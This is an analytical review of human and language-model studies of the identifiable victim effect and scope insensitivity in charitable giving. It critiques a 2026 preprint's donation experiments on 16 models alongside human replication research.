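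If journals accept small studies that find an effect and reject those that don't, an average of the published results will be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the studies in the meta-analysis and found moderate evidence of this publication bias. After allowing for it, they estimated the correlation at .002. They calculated that the results were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, point out that the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

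### Two failed replications

Maier and colleagues also repeated the central comparison from *Sympathy and callousness*, with some changes to the method. They detected no effect of identification on giving. Partial eta squared was .000 (95 percent confidence interval .000 to .003), compared with .06 in the original study. The top of the new interval corresponds to a d of about 0.11, so the replication is hard to reconcile with an effect near the original size.

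Majumder and colleagues more closely followed the study they were replicating, the experiment with 112 students. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and kept 1,835 after exclusions they had specified in advance. The participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. Identifying a single child made no difference to how much they offered. The interaction between identification and number had a partial eta squared of .00, compared with .062 in the original. Participants' distress did not show the original pattern either.

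The $5 limit may explain this failure better than the imaginary money does, because the students in the original experiment had not paid anything either. Those students could name any sum, while the Americans offered about $3 on average and many offered the full $5, which left little room for a higher gift to an identified child. But people still offered less for identified children when the researchers described them as Russian rather than American (d = 0.24), so a similarly large preference for identified victims should have shown up too.

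Real money matters more for the other experiments. Kogut and Ritov got their most convincing result from students who had 20 shekels in hand, a situation Majumder and colleagues did not test. People giving up imaginary money have little reason to consult their feelings about the child, so identification may affect what people pay more than what they say they would pay. But the early studies collected real payments from small samples, and the earlier hypothetical experiments also found the effect.

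The studies also sampled different people. Kogut and Ritov studied Israeli undergraduates and suspected that the effect was confined to victims from the donor's own social group. Majumder and colleagues included a version with children identified as American, but the effect still did not appear. Culture could still matter, because Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people from more collectivist cultures in Israel tended to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. If the singularity effect depends this much on culture, it is unlikely to be a general feature of human judgment.

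Two replications are not many, and they are not fully independent, since Gilad Feldman worked on both. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online index of replications, lists only the one by Majumder's team. The evidence now favors an average effect close to zero in surveys of this kind, but it doesn't show whether people still respond to a photograph of one child when they have cash in their hands.

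### What a model could be inheriting

If a language model gives a named child far more than an anonymous one, but ordinary people hardly do this, the model is unlikely to have learned it from a general habit of human judgment. Fundraising text is a more likely source, because charities can keep featuring one child whether or not it raises more money. For their most famous experiment, Small and her colleagues took both Rokia's story and the famine figures from Save the Children's website, which is the kind of writing that models train on.

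Research reports are another possible source. Kogut and Ritov's first paper had more than a thousand citations by early 2024, and many of the works citing it will present the effect as an established fact.

The size of a model's preference can help show which human results it resembles, provided that researchers compare ratios of money rather than values of d. In 2007, people gave about 2.4 times as much to Rokia as they gave in response to the famine figures, while the Americans in the 2024 replication offered nearly the same for identified and anonymous children. A model that gives a named child twice as much would be closer to the early literature than to those Americans.

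The effect may be real but conditional. People might favor a single poor child with a photograph when they are giving away their own money, but treat most other victims the same whether or not they are identified. A model that inherited this narrower habit should favor Rokia but show no preference for, say, a named adult in debt. A model that had only learned the conventions of charity appeals might do the same, because appeals tend to feature children like Rokia. To tell these apart, researchers would have to describe the same child outside an appeal and see whether the model still favors her.

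News reports could also lead a model to predict a stronger effect than experiments support. Jessica McClure was an identified victim, but she was also on television across the United States, and a huge audience can donate $700,000 even if each viewer is only slightly moved. Reporters cover cases like hers far more than appeals for named children that raise very little.

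## Tests of the identifiable victim effect in language models

Raiyan's April 2026 preprint appears to be the only large test so far of whether language models favor identified victims. It covers 16 models from nine developers and 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. On average, the models gave a little more to an identified child than to victims who appeared only in statistics. But some models did the opposite, and the published figures suggest that the study collected far fewer distinct answers than that total.

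### A donation survey for models

Experiment 1 adapts the comparison in *Sympathy and callousness* between Rokia's story and famine figures. The model reads that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and may give any part of it to Save the Children. It then reads either Rokia's story or figures about hunger in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia, and chooses how much of this imaginary money to give, in whole dollars from zero to five.

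Raiyan used five versions of each text so that the results would not depend on a single wording. One version replaces Rokia with Moussa, a nine-year-old boy from Niger. Some prompts ask what the model would donate, and others ask what a typical person should donate or what the model would advise. Some prompts also give the model a role, such as a participant in a behavioral economics study.

The models answered each prompt several times, at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raiyan planned three runs at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and ten at 0.7, where it sometimes picks a less likely one.

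After choosing a donation, the model rates its reactions, such as how upsetting it finds the situation. Experiments 8 to 10 use a longer list of ratings that separates distress (feeling worried, upset or troubled) from empathy (feeling sympathy or compassion). Experiment 7 varies the number of victims, and Experiment 10 varies their country. Experiments 2, 4, 5 and 6 add warnings, side-by-side choices, warm-up tasks or instructions about how to reason.

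Raiyan reused the 2007 letters, whose main flaw is that only Rokia's letter promises that a gift will do some good. A model that gives more to Rokia could be responding to that promise.

### A small average over very different models

In Experiment 1, the models gave $4.06 on average to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones, a difference of 27 cents or about 7 percent. The pooled effect size (d) was 0.223. The results for individual models ranged from a strong preference for identified victims to a fairly strong preference for statistical ones:

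| Model | Identified | Statistical | d, all runs | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | No scatter |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | Not given | 0.41 |
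| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Of the 16 models, eight gave significantly more to identified victims, and two (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2) gave significantly more to statistical ones. Raiyan suggests that models tuned heavily to be helpful favor the identified child, while models built for reasoning favor the statistical victims. GPT-OSS-120B does not fit this explanation, because it has the second-largest preference for identified victims even though OpenAI built it to reason before answering.

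Gemini 2.5 Flash and the tuned version of Llama 3 8B gave the full $5 every time. Because they already gave everything to famine victims, they could not give more to Rokia, so their results are weak evidence about whether they favor identified victims. Leaving these two models out raises the pooled d to 0.265. Despite always giving $5, Gemini 2.5 Flash can respond strongly to a story about a victim when the scale leaves room for a difference. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for a different bias, the virtuous victim effect, which is a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest effect of the models tested, rating victims 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale.

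The averages of $4.06 and $3.79 cannot cover all 3,726 trials that Raiyan reports for Experiment 1, because the paper also gives averages for all the trials by temperature, and none of these exceeds $3.63. The degrees of freedom in one of the statistical tests, which depend on the number of trials, imply about 1,855 trials, or about half the total. Over all 3,726 trials, the difference shrinks to about 17 cents and d to about 0.13.

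The other half of the trials must have averaged roughly $3 in both conditions. Models gave similar amounts in Experiments 2 to 6, where they always played the role of a participant. The headline figures therefore probably come from the trials without a role.

Three later experiments include a condition much like Experiment 1, with no warning, comparison or instruction about reasoning. The identified child received about 36 cents more in Experiment 2, 16 cents more in Experiment 4 and 17 cents more in Experiment 6. In Experiment 10, which used longer stories about sick children, the pooled d was above 1. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the text.

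### Five answers repeated many times

The published averages suggest that running the same prompt repeatedly added very little information. At a temperature of 0.7, most models gave 50 answers per condition, ten for each of the five texts. A single answer of $4 instead of $5 would change an average over 50 answers by two cents. Yet for every model with a full set of answers, both averages are exact multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if a model repeated its answer to each text in all ten runs.

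If that is what happened, each average at each temperature rests on five different answers, and chance could explain why some models seem to change their preference with temperature. GPT-OSS-120B gave slightly more to statistical victims at temperature 0 and far more to identified ones at 0.7, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Raiyan suggests that these models have conflicting tendencies that appear at different temperatures. But GPT-OSS-120B gave identified children $5 in all 50 trials at 0.7 and only $3.80 on average at 0. If the 50 answers were independent, $5 was almost certainly its most likely answer, and it should also have given $5 at 0. Perhaps the software saved the first answer and reused it, though the published tables can't confirm this.

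Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.30 could come from just three of its 130 answers. At a temperature of 0.7, it averaged exactly $3.00 in both conditions. At 0, it averaged $3.00 for the statistics and $2.80 for identified children, which is what we would see if it gave one of the five children $2 instead of $3 in all three runs. Nearly all its other answers would then have been $3, and with so little variation, an overall difference of five cents between the conditions is enough to produce a moderate d. Kimi K2.5, which had the largest d of all, gave only 35 usable answers.

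Raiyan planned to treat repeated runs as replicates, not independent observations. But the p-values for individual models match a calculation that counts every answer as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the results. A more cautious analysis treats each of the 16 models as one observation and gives an average d of 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. Models of this kind may well favor identified victims on average, but the data do not rule out an average of zero. The code and data are public, so other researchers could check whether the repeated answers are a fault in the method.

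### Whether tuning strengthens the effect

Raiyan's main evidence that tuning strengthens the effect is a comparison between two versions of Llama 3 70B. The effect size (d) was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the tuned version.

In dollars, the two are much closer:

| | Identified | Statistical | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 1.38 |
| Tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.25 |

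The tuned version gave more in both conditions, but its extra gift to identified victims was only 13 cents larger than the base model's, and its preference for them was smaller as a ratio. Most of the change in d comes from the tuned model's gifts varying less. Dividing each difference by its d gives a standard deviation of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one. Tuning seems to have made the model more generous and much more consistent. It may also have strengthened the preference, but the data cannot show this because the tuned model could not give an identified child more than $5.

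Even if the preference did grow, the comparison would not show that preference training caused the growth. The tuned version also went through instruction tuning, and the example answers used in that stage could have had the same effect as the ratings used in preference training. Raiyan acknowledges that several differences in training may contribute, but titles the discussion of this evidence "RLHF Amplifies the IVE" (identifiable victim effect). Separating the two stages would require a version of the model saved after instruction tuning and before preference training.

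Base models also have trouble with the survey's format. At a temperature of 0.7, the base version of Llama 3 70B gave 80 usable answers, while the tuned version gave 100. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave so few that Raiyan considers its apparent preference for statistical victims unreliable. Even so, Raiyan counts this model's result in the discussion as evidence that tuning strengthens the effect. Raiyan also cites the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, but both are tuned and they differ in size, so comparing them cannot show what tuning does.

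The base model's result may matter more than the comparison. The base model has learned only to continue text, so if it gives more to an identified child, the preference could come from general text. Cheung and colleagues found no such sign for omission bias, which appeared only in their chatbot version of Llama. But the identified-victim survey reads like a charity appeal, so the base model may simply be continuing it the way such appeals usually go. Its preference, like the other models', is also based on few distinct answers.

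### Wording, groups and detail

In Experiment 3, the models read one of three short passages before deciding how much to give. The first stated that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and the second that people react less strongly to statistics than to specific victims. The third stated that favoring identified victims is irrational and included a request that the model be consistent. The models gave more to identified victims after all three passages (d = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27, respectively), and the differences between these values could easily be due to chance.

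The first two passages repeat a comparison from *Sympathy and callousness*, where the order of emphasis made no detectable difference to people either. The result for the third passage is more surprising, because that passage directly asks for consistent giving. It raised gifts overall but left most of the gap between the two kinds of victim. A model may not detect any inconsistency to correct, since Rokia and the famine appear in separate conversations.

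Experiment 8 adapts Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight. The models read either a bare description of the children's illness or a full story with names, ages and personal details, and some read versions in between. The average gifts for the two extremes were:

| | Bare description | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.59 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.59 |

A full story raised gifts to one child by 26 cents (d = 0.25) and to eight children by 46 cents (d = 0.38). The models therefore did not show the singularity effect, Kogut and Ritov's finding that identification increased giving only when there was a single victim. They also differed from the Americans in the 2024 replication, who gave no more to identified victims in any condition. One reason may be that the group story briefly describes each child, including a boy who helped his father tend goats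 and a girl who dreamed of going to school. Kogut and Ritov's students saw only a photograph, a name and an age for each child.

With full stories, the models gave eight children almost exactly as much as one, which Raiyan describes as "perfect quantity neglect". The models could give at most $5 and were not told what treatment cost, so they had no information about whether the same sum would help less when divided among eight children.

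Experiment 9 added details about a single child in six steps. Adding an age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. Adding the child's gender, name and location then lowered the average to $3.27, and a full story raised it to $3.62. A straight line through these results explains almost none of the variation.

If identification were the cause, a name should have helped. Raiyan suggests that a few demographic facts make the child seem like an entry in a database and calls this "demographic detail fatigue", but no experiment tests that explanation. Some of the added details also indicate greater need, and the models may have been responding to that rather than to identification. Raiyan acknowledges that an age of seven shows the victim is young and vulnerable, and the full story adds that Rokia weighs only 28 pounds.

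Other tests also suggest that vivid descriptions of suffering can affect a model's moral judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people changed their judgments of moral dilemmas when a new version stressed fear or pain, for example by mentioning a dying patient's trembling hands, and models often did too. But in cases about assisted death, most models gave much the same answer however much agony the text described, perhaps because developers had trained them to be cautious about the subject.

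### Imitating a participant

In Experiments 2 to 10, every prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction is predicting what a person would donate, and may advise a real donor differently.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) tested how accurately models can simulate people by having them stand in for samples of participants in classic experiments. The models reproduced several well-known results, including those of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. A model does well on this kind of test if it accurately simulates a biased participant, even if its own recommendations would be free of the bias.

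Such prompts can greatly change some models' answers. The more recent *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt presented the exercise as a routine group task, the model never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83 percent of the critical trials. In some of its answers, it identified the correct line and then chose the wrong one. Two Llama models' answers hardly changed when the prompt named the experiment.

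Bose did not test the identifiable victim effect, and Raiyan's participant prompt did not name it. But GPT-OSS-120B also showed one of the largest effects in Raiyan's study, and it may have recognized the setting, since Rokia's story appears in a famous experiment and in many discussions of it.

Familiar wording can make a model's judgments look more human than they are. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models closely matched people's judgments of 30 established moral scenarios, but the match weakened when researchers made small wording changes that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated both campaigns about equally. A fair test of whether models inherit the identifiable victim effect would therefore need new victims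 and settings, described in wording not taken from the published experiments.

Imitation cannot easily explain everything Raiyan found. If the models had been reproducing published results, they should have shown the singularity effect in Experiment 8, since Kogut and Ritov's work is well known. The main result of Experiment 1 also probably comes from trials without the participant role, although the prompt in those trials still put the model in a participant's position by stating that it had earned $5 for filling in a survey. Experiment 1 included an advisor role, which could help to separate advice from imitation, but Raiyan does not report results separately for each role.

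### The comparison with people

Raiyan describes the pooled d of 0.223 as about twice the human effect for a single victim, using Lee and Feeley's average of roughly 0.1. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model effect "closely tracks" the human one. Both descriptions depend on which human result we choose for the comparison:

| Human result | Effect in people | Effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Feeley's average | d of about 0.1 | About twice as large |
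| The same average after correcting for publication bias | Close to zero | Larger |
| The first Rokia experiment | d of nearly 0.5 | Less than half as large |

The comparison with Lee and Feeley is also uneven because their average includes studies in which people learned very little about the victim. Raiyan attributes the larger effect in models partly to stories designed to include as many identifying details as possible. A fairer human baseline would come from people who had read the same stories.

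Even then, the values of d would be hard to compare, because the variation in the pooled model results comes largely from differences between models. For example, one model gives $5 every time and another nearly always gives $3. In dollar terms, the models in Experiment 1 gave identified victims 7 percent more, whereas people in 2007 gave them 2.4 times as much.

Raiyan also calls the identifiable victim effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology". The paper cites Maier and colleagues' replication to argue that real stakes may weaken the effect, but the replication found no effect. The large effects in some models are therefore more likely to come from fundraising text or research papers than from a common human preference.

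Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman at the Hebrew University compared about a thousand people with models in the same situations, such as deciding how much to donate to the founder of a nonprofit. According to GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), both people and models favored those who seemed competent and honest, but the models were more rigid and often disagreed with one another. Dover and Lerman did not compare identified victims with statistical ones, but their design would make it easier to compare how people and models respond to each.

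### Self-rated distress

In Experiment 8, models that read more detailed stories tended to report more distress and give more. Raiyan used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one factor's effect on another passes through a third. On this estimate, distress accounted for about 27 percent of the effect of identification on donations, and empathy for about 6 percent. Raiyan compares this with Kogut and Ritov's finding that distress, not empathic concern, predicted people's donations.

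The order of the answers undermines this analysis. The prompt told each model to state its donation before its ratings. Because a model writes its text in sequence, the distress rating could depend on the donation but not the reverse, though a model that reasons before answering might settle both in advance. People who answer in the same order could at least have felt upset before they decided how much to give.

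A model can also produce a high distress rating without feeling anything. Its training text contains many descriptions of people who are upset by a child's suffering and then give money, so the text it predicts tends to pair high distress ratings with large gifts. Raiyan accepts that the ratings may reproduce the responses people expect. They show that models connect words about distress with generous donations, but not whether the models have feelings.

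### Peer review and later models

The paper was still under peer review in June 2026, according to Raiyan's website. As of early October, there was no sign of an independent replication or a similar test on later models.

The *BAIT* benchmark (2026) tests whether models can spot wording in news stories that may trigger a reader's biases, including the identifiable victim effect. One example describes Emma, a seven-year-old who loved football and died of a preventable disease, and includes the question of how many more Emmas we must lose. A version that also gives the disease's yearly death toll does not count as a trigger. A model could pass this test and still give more money to an identified victim like Emma, because recognizing an emotional appeal and dividing a budget are different tasks.

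The benchmark's definition also treats as settled that one named victim produces a "far stronger" response than statistics, despite the failed replications in people.

Raiyan's findings apply to the model versions available in March and April 2026. Raiyan warns that the effect sizes may not hold for later models.

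## Numbers of victims in human and model judgments

The number of victims in a question can be the number of people in danger or the number a gift would save, and a sensible donor responds differently to each. Experiments on people and on models often don't make clear which number is changing. As a result, only some of the responses that researchers present as insensitivity to numbers are easy to defend.

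### What people do as the number rises

In the best-known study, researchers asked separate groups of people what they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets so that migrating birds would stop drowning in them. One group read that the ponds affected 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88, according to *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an online post about a similar test on a chatbot. The offer per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents.

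A limited budget explains why nobody offered $8,000 for the largest group, as a proportional response would require. But a household that can spare $80 can usually spare $90, so budgets do not explain why offers did not rise at all when there were ten times as many birds. Perhaps everyone pictured something similar, such as one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and based their offer on how that image made them feel. Or people may have been paying for the satisfaction of contributing, which is about the same for any number of birds.

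Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, kept the number of lives saved the same and changed the number at risk. In Raiyan's summary, people judged an intervention significantly more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. It is a form of *psychic numbing*, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

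*Compassion fade* is a stronger pattern, in which the total response falls as well as the response per victim. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that as the number of children in danger rose from one to two to eight, people reported less positive feeling, and sensors on their faces recorded less activity in a cheek muscle used for smiling. This suggests that compassion can start to fade with the second child. But a smile is an odd sign of compassion for a child in danger, so the muscle activity may have reflected how pleasant people found the thought of helping.

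A much larger experiment found the opposite. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated a 2011 study by Cameron and Payne, who thought people suppress their feelings for large groups because helping many people looks expensive. In the original, 120 people read about one or eight children from Darfur. Those who knew they would be asked for a donation felt more compassion for the single child, and the others felt more for the eight. The 1,177 Americans in the repeat felt more compassion for the eight children whether or not they had been told to expect a request (partial eta squared = .020, or a d of about 0.28). Their mood also worsened more after they saw eight children.

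Hagman and colleagues asked these participants to imagine having $25, and 613 said they would give some of it. Neither the share willing to give nor the average amount differed reliably between one child and eight. The study is a weak test of Cameron and Payne's theory because more than half of the people who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request anyway. This does not affect the comparison of one child with eight.

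Hagman and colleagues report that results in the wider literature are also mixed, ranging from a medium-sized preference for the single victim to a small preference for the many, with some studies finding no difference. So compassion fade is not a dependable feature of human judgment. Psychic numbing is harder to rule out. Even the Americans who felt more compassion for eight children reported far less than eight times as much, but the rating scale they used did not allow such an answer.

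### Four response curves

These results are easier to compare if we write the response as a function of the number of people, N. Suppose donors are paying toward a flood wall that will protect everyone in a town, so N is both the number in danger and the number saved. The table shows four donors who would each give $10 for a town of ten people but respond differently to larger towns.

| Curve | Gift in dollars | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
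|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | N | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Power, exponent 0.5 | 3.16 × N^0.5 | $10 | $31.60 | $100 |
| Logarithmic | 2.17 ln N + 5 | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| Declining | 12 − 0.87 ln N | $10 | $8 | $6 |

If a town doubles in size, the proportional donor doubles her gift. The donor with the power curve multiplies hers by 1.41, whatever the town's original size. The logarithmic donor gives $1.50 more, and the declining donor gives 60 cents less.

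Every row but the first shows psychic numbing, because the gift per person falls as the number of victims rises. For a town of a thousand, the gift per person is ten cents on the power curve and two cents on the logarithmic one. Only the declining curve shows compassion fade.

In the bird survey, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by only 10 percent, which corresponds to a power curve with an exponent of about 0.02. A logarithmic curve that adds $4 for every tenfold increase fits about as well. A power curve with a very small exponent is almost impossible to tell from a logarithmic one, because N^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln N when ρ is near zero.

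A flattening curve can also explain Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' result. Suppose people feel the harm of N deaths as the square root of N. A program that saves 900 people out of 1,000 reduces the felt harm from 31.6 to 10, a drop of 21.6. A program that saves 900 people out of 100,000 reduces it from 316.2 to 314.8, a drop of 1.4. The second program seems about one-fifteenth as valuable, although it saves as many people. People who judge by the share of victims saved (90 percent against 0.9 percent) would also prefer the first program, so we cannot tell from this result whether people use that share or feel harm along a flattening curve.

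### The number in danger and the number a gift saves

Most donors add a few dollars to a relief effort far larger than their gift, rather than funding a project that protects everyone at risk. If each dollar saves k people, a gift of g dollars saves k × g people, which does not depend on N, the number of people in need. A donor's $5 feeds the same number of people whether a thousand or three million are hungry, provided that it cannot feed them all. A response that does not change with N is then correct, even for someone who thinks every life counts equally.

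The size of a crisis can still matter indirectly. In a large crisis, aid may cost less per person because agencies can buy food in bulk, which is a reason to give more, but it may cost more if the roads are full of refugees. A small emergency may already have all the money it needs. But a donor who knows what the next dollar will do doesn't need to know the total number of victims.

The experiments differ in which number changes:

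| Experiment | Number in danger | Number saved | Response if every life counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | Rises | Rises with it | Rises |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | Rises | Stays the same | Flat |
| Kogut and Ritov's sick children | Rises from one to eight | Rises from one to eight | Rises |
| Raiyan's Experiment 7 | Rises from one to three million | Not stated | Flat, if $5 goes equally far |

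In Kogut and Ritov's main experiments, saving one child cost the same 1.5 million shekels as saving eight. A student who gave 20 shekels therefore paid for one 75,000th of a rescue in either case, but the group's rescue saved eight times as many lives. This makes failing to give more to the group harder to defend than in an ordinary famine appeal, unless the number of lives saved should not matter in the way most people assume.

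The answers to the bird survey are also hard to defend as a response to what the money would do, because the nets would have protected all the birds. Participants in the study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues departed from equal counting in another way. They valued the same number of lives differently depending on how many were at risk.

### From one victim to three million

Raiyan's Experiment 7 tested how the 16 models responded to 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 3,000,000 hungry children. Each number appeared in a plain version and in one with added context, such as the remark that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. Each model again had an imaginary $5 to give in whole dollars.

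Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell about 28 percent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. This difference is large compared with the spread around each average (d of about 1.0). But the number of victims explained little of the variation across all the answers, 6 percent with a logarithmic curve and 2 percent with a straight line. Added context raised gifts somewhat for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

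Raiyan writes that a rational agent should give more as the number of victims rises, ideally in proportion. Proportional giving has strange results on a $5 scale. A model that gave $5 for three million children would give 17 cents for 100,000 and less than a cent for 1,000. Since it must answer in whole dollars, it would give nothing to five of the six groups.

The weaker standard, that the gift should at least rise with the number of victims, depends on what the gift achieves. The prompts state how many children face starvation but not how many a donation would save. If $5 buys the same amount of food in every version, a model that gives the same sum each time is not making a mistake. Raiyan found that the number of victims explained none of the variation in the answers of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B, a result the paper classes as "total scale neglect". We cannot tell from the published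 results whether those models ignored the number or gave the right answer to the question as written.

The prompts are also confusing about where the money goes. The general instructions say that donations will go toward the food crisis in "Southern Africa and Ethiopia", but the children in the printed examples live in Mali, in West Africa. Taken literally, these statements give no reason for the number of children in Mali to affect a model's gift.

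A response that falls as the number of victims rises is harder to justify than one that stays flat, because nothing in the prompt suggests that $5 does less good in a larger famine. Charities do not divide each gift among all the hungry, so a model would be wrong to reason that the money would be spread too thinly to help anyone. The decline looks like a fault in the models' answers, though the number of victims may not be what causes it.

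The printed example for one victim names a six-year-old, Amara, while the one for 100,000 refers only to children. Some of the fall could therefore be the identifiable victim effect, if Amara received more because she has a name and an age. The figures provide slight evidence for this. The scatter across all the answers was about $1, so an R squared of .06 implies that the fitted curve falls by about 11 cents for each tenfold increase in victims, or roughly 70 cents over the whole range (assuming equal numbers of answers for each group size). The actual gap between one victim and three million was 91 cents. An extra sum for Amara could explain the difference, but so could an unusually low average for three million.

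Names probably don't explain the whole drop. In the barest version of Experiment 8, which had no names, eight children still received 20 cents less than one child, a much smaller drop.

Raiyan describes the decline as the concave curve of psychophysical numbing. A rising concave curve flattens, so each further victim adds less than the one before. The fitted curve in Experiment 7 is logarithmic and falling, which makes it convex, and each further victim lowers the response. The models therefore showed compassion fade. This matters for the question of inheritance because the evidence for compassion fade in people is weaker than the evidence for numbing. The models were also playing participants here, and could have learned from published research that participants give less to larger groups.

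The models also differed. Raiyan reports a steep decline for Llama 3 70B, where the number of victims explained 33 percent of the variation. The study planned to run each text 13 times, and the total number of answers works out at about 13 per model for each version of each group size. Each model's average for a given group size may therefore depend on just two wordings, one plain and one with context.

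A clearer test would state what the money does. One set of prompts could say that $5 feeds one child for a week and vary only the number of hungry children. The size of the gift should then stay the same. Another set could describe a vaccine shipment that protects either ten children or a thousand for the same price. A model whose judgments give weight to each life should value the larger shipment more. Either all the children or none of them would need to be named.

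### An early chatbot and a study of money

The informal test that cites the bird survey is mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. The model was asked what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that made each affected employee lose one day of work a week. The range it suggested stopped changing once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce.

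The answers hardly changed when the problem kept the affected employees from working at all, which should have made it five times as bad for people on a five-day week. Asking the model to explain its reasoning did not fix this. When all the questions came in one conversation, starting with the smallest percentage, the answers did rise with the size of the problem.

*Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?* describes its test as "quick and dirty", and the test concerned a company's budget for a problem affecting employees, not aid to victims. The company loses more when more employees are affected, so the most it should be willing to pay also rises. But a reasonable budget also depends on the cost of a solution, and a software fix may cost the same for a quarter of the staff as for all of them. The post considers both inheritance from humans and an independent shortcut as explanations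 for the flat answers, but has no evidence that could separate them.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran a far more careful study, on sums of money and not on lives. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). For each model, the researchers simulated at least 30 participants and fitted a power curve to the ratings:

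rating = β × x^ρ

Here x is the sum of money, β sets the overall strength of the ratings, and ρ is the exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean the ratings rise in proportion to the money.

When the nine instruction-tuned models rated each sum in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The best-known estimate from human choices about money is 0.88. The table shows how much a rating rises with such exponents when the sum doubles and when it increases 60-fold, from the smallest amount to the largest.

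| Exponent | Where it comes from | Effect of doubling the sum | From £0.20 to £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest value, sums rated separately | Up 0.7 percent | Up 4 percent |
| 0.37 | Highest value, sums rated separately | Up 29 percent | 4.5 times as high |
| 0.88 | Human choices about money | Up 84 percent | 37 times as high |
| 0.98 | GPT-5-nano, sums rated together | Up 97 percent | 55 times as high |

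GPT-4o-mini's exponents were at the low end, at 0.03 or less. It rated winning as good and losing as bad almost regardless of the amount, so a few pence got nearly as strong a rating as several pounds.

The flat ratings depended on how the researchers asked for them. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models rated the sums one at a time but could see their earlier answers, the exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. Marks and Vollberg found the same progression when the models rated percentage changes in the price of a stock.

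A model that sees only one sum has no information about what +50 is meant to represent. If it treats £5 as a typical good result, it will rate £5 highly, and it would do the same for £1 or £12. A low exponent may therefore reflect an undefined scale more than a judgment that £12 is hardly better than 20 pence.

The models' choices support this reading. Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure sum and a gamble. Five of the nine tuned models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 percent of the time when it had the lower. A model that valued £12 only 4 percent more than 20 pence could not have done this. In most conditions, a model's own ratings did not explain its choices better than the sums of money did.

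The base model Llama 3.1 405B also had a very low exponent, about 0.07, though Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. The flattening may therefore come from general text, where people describe small and large wins in much the same words.

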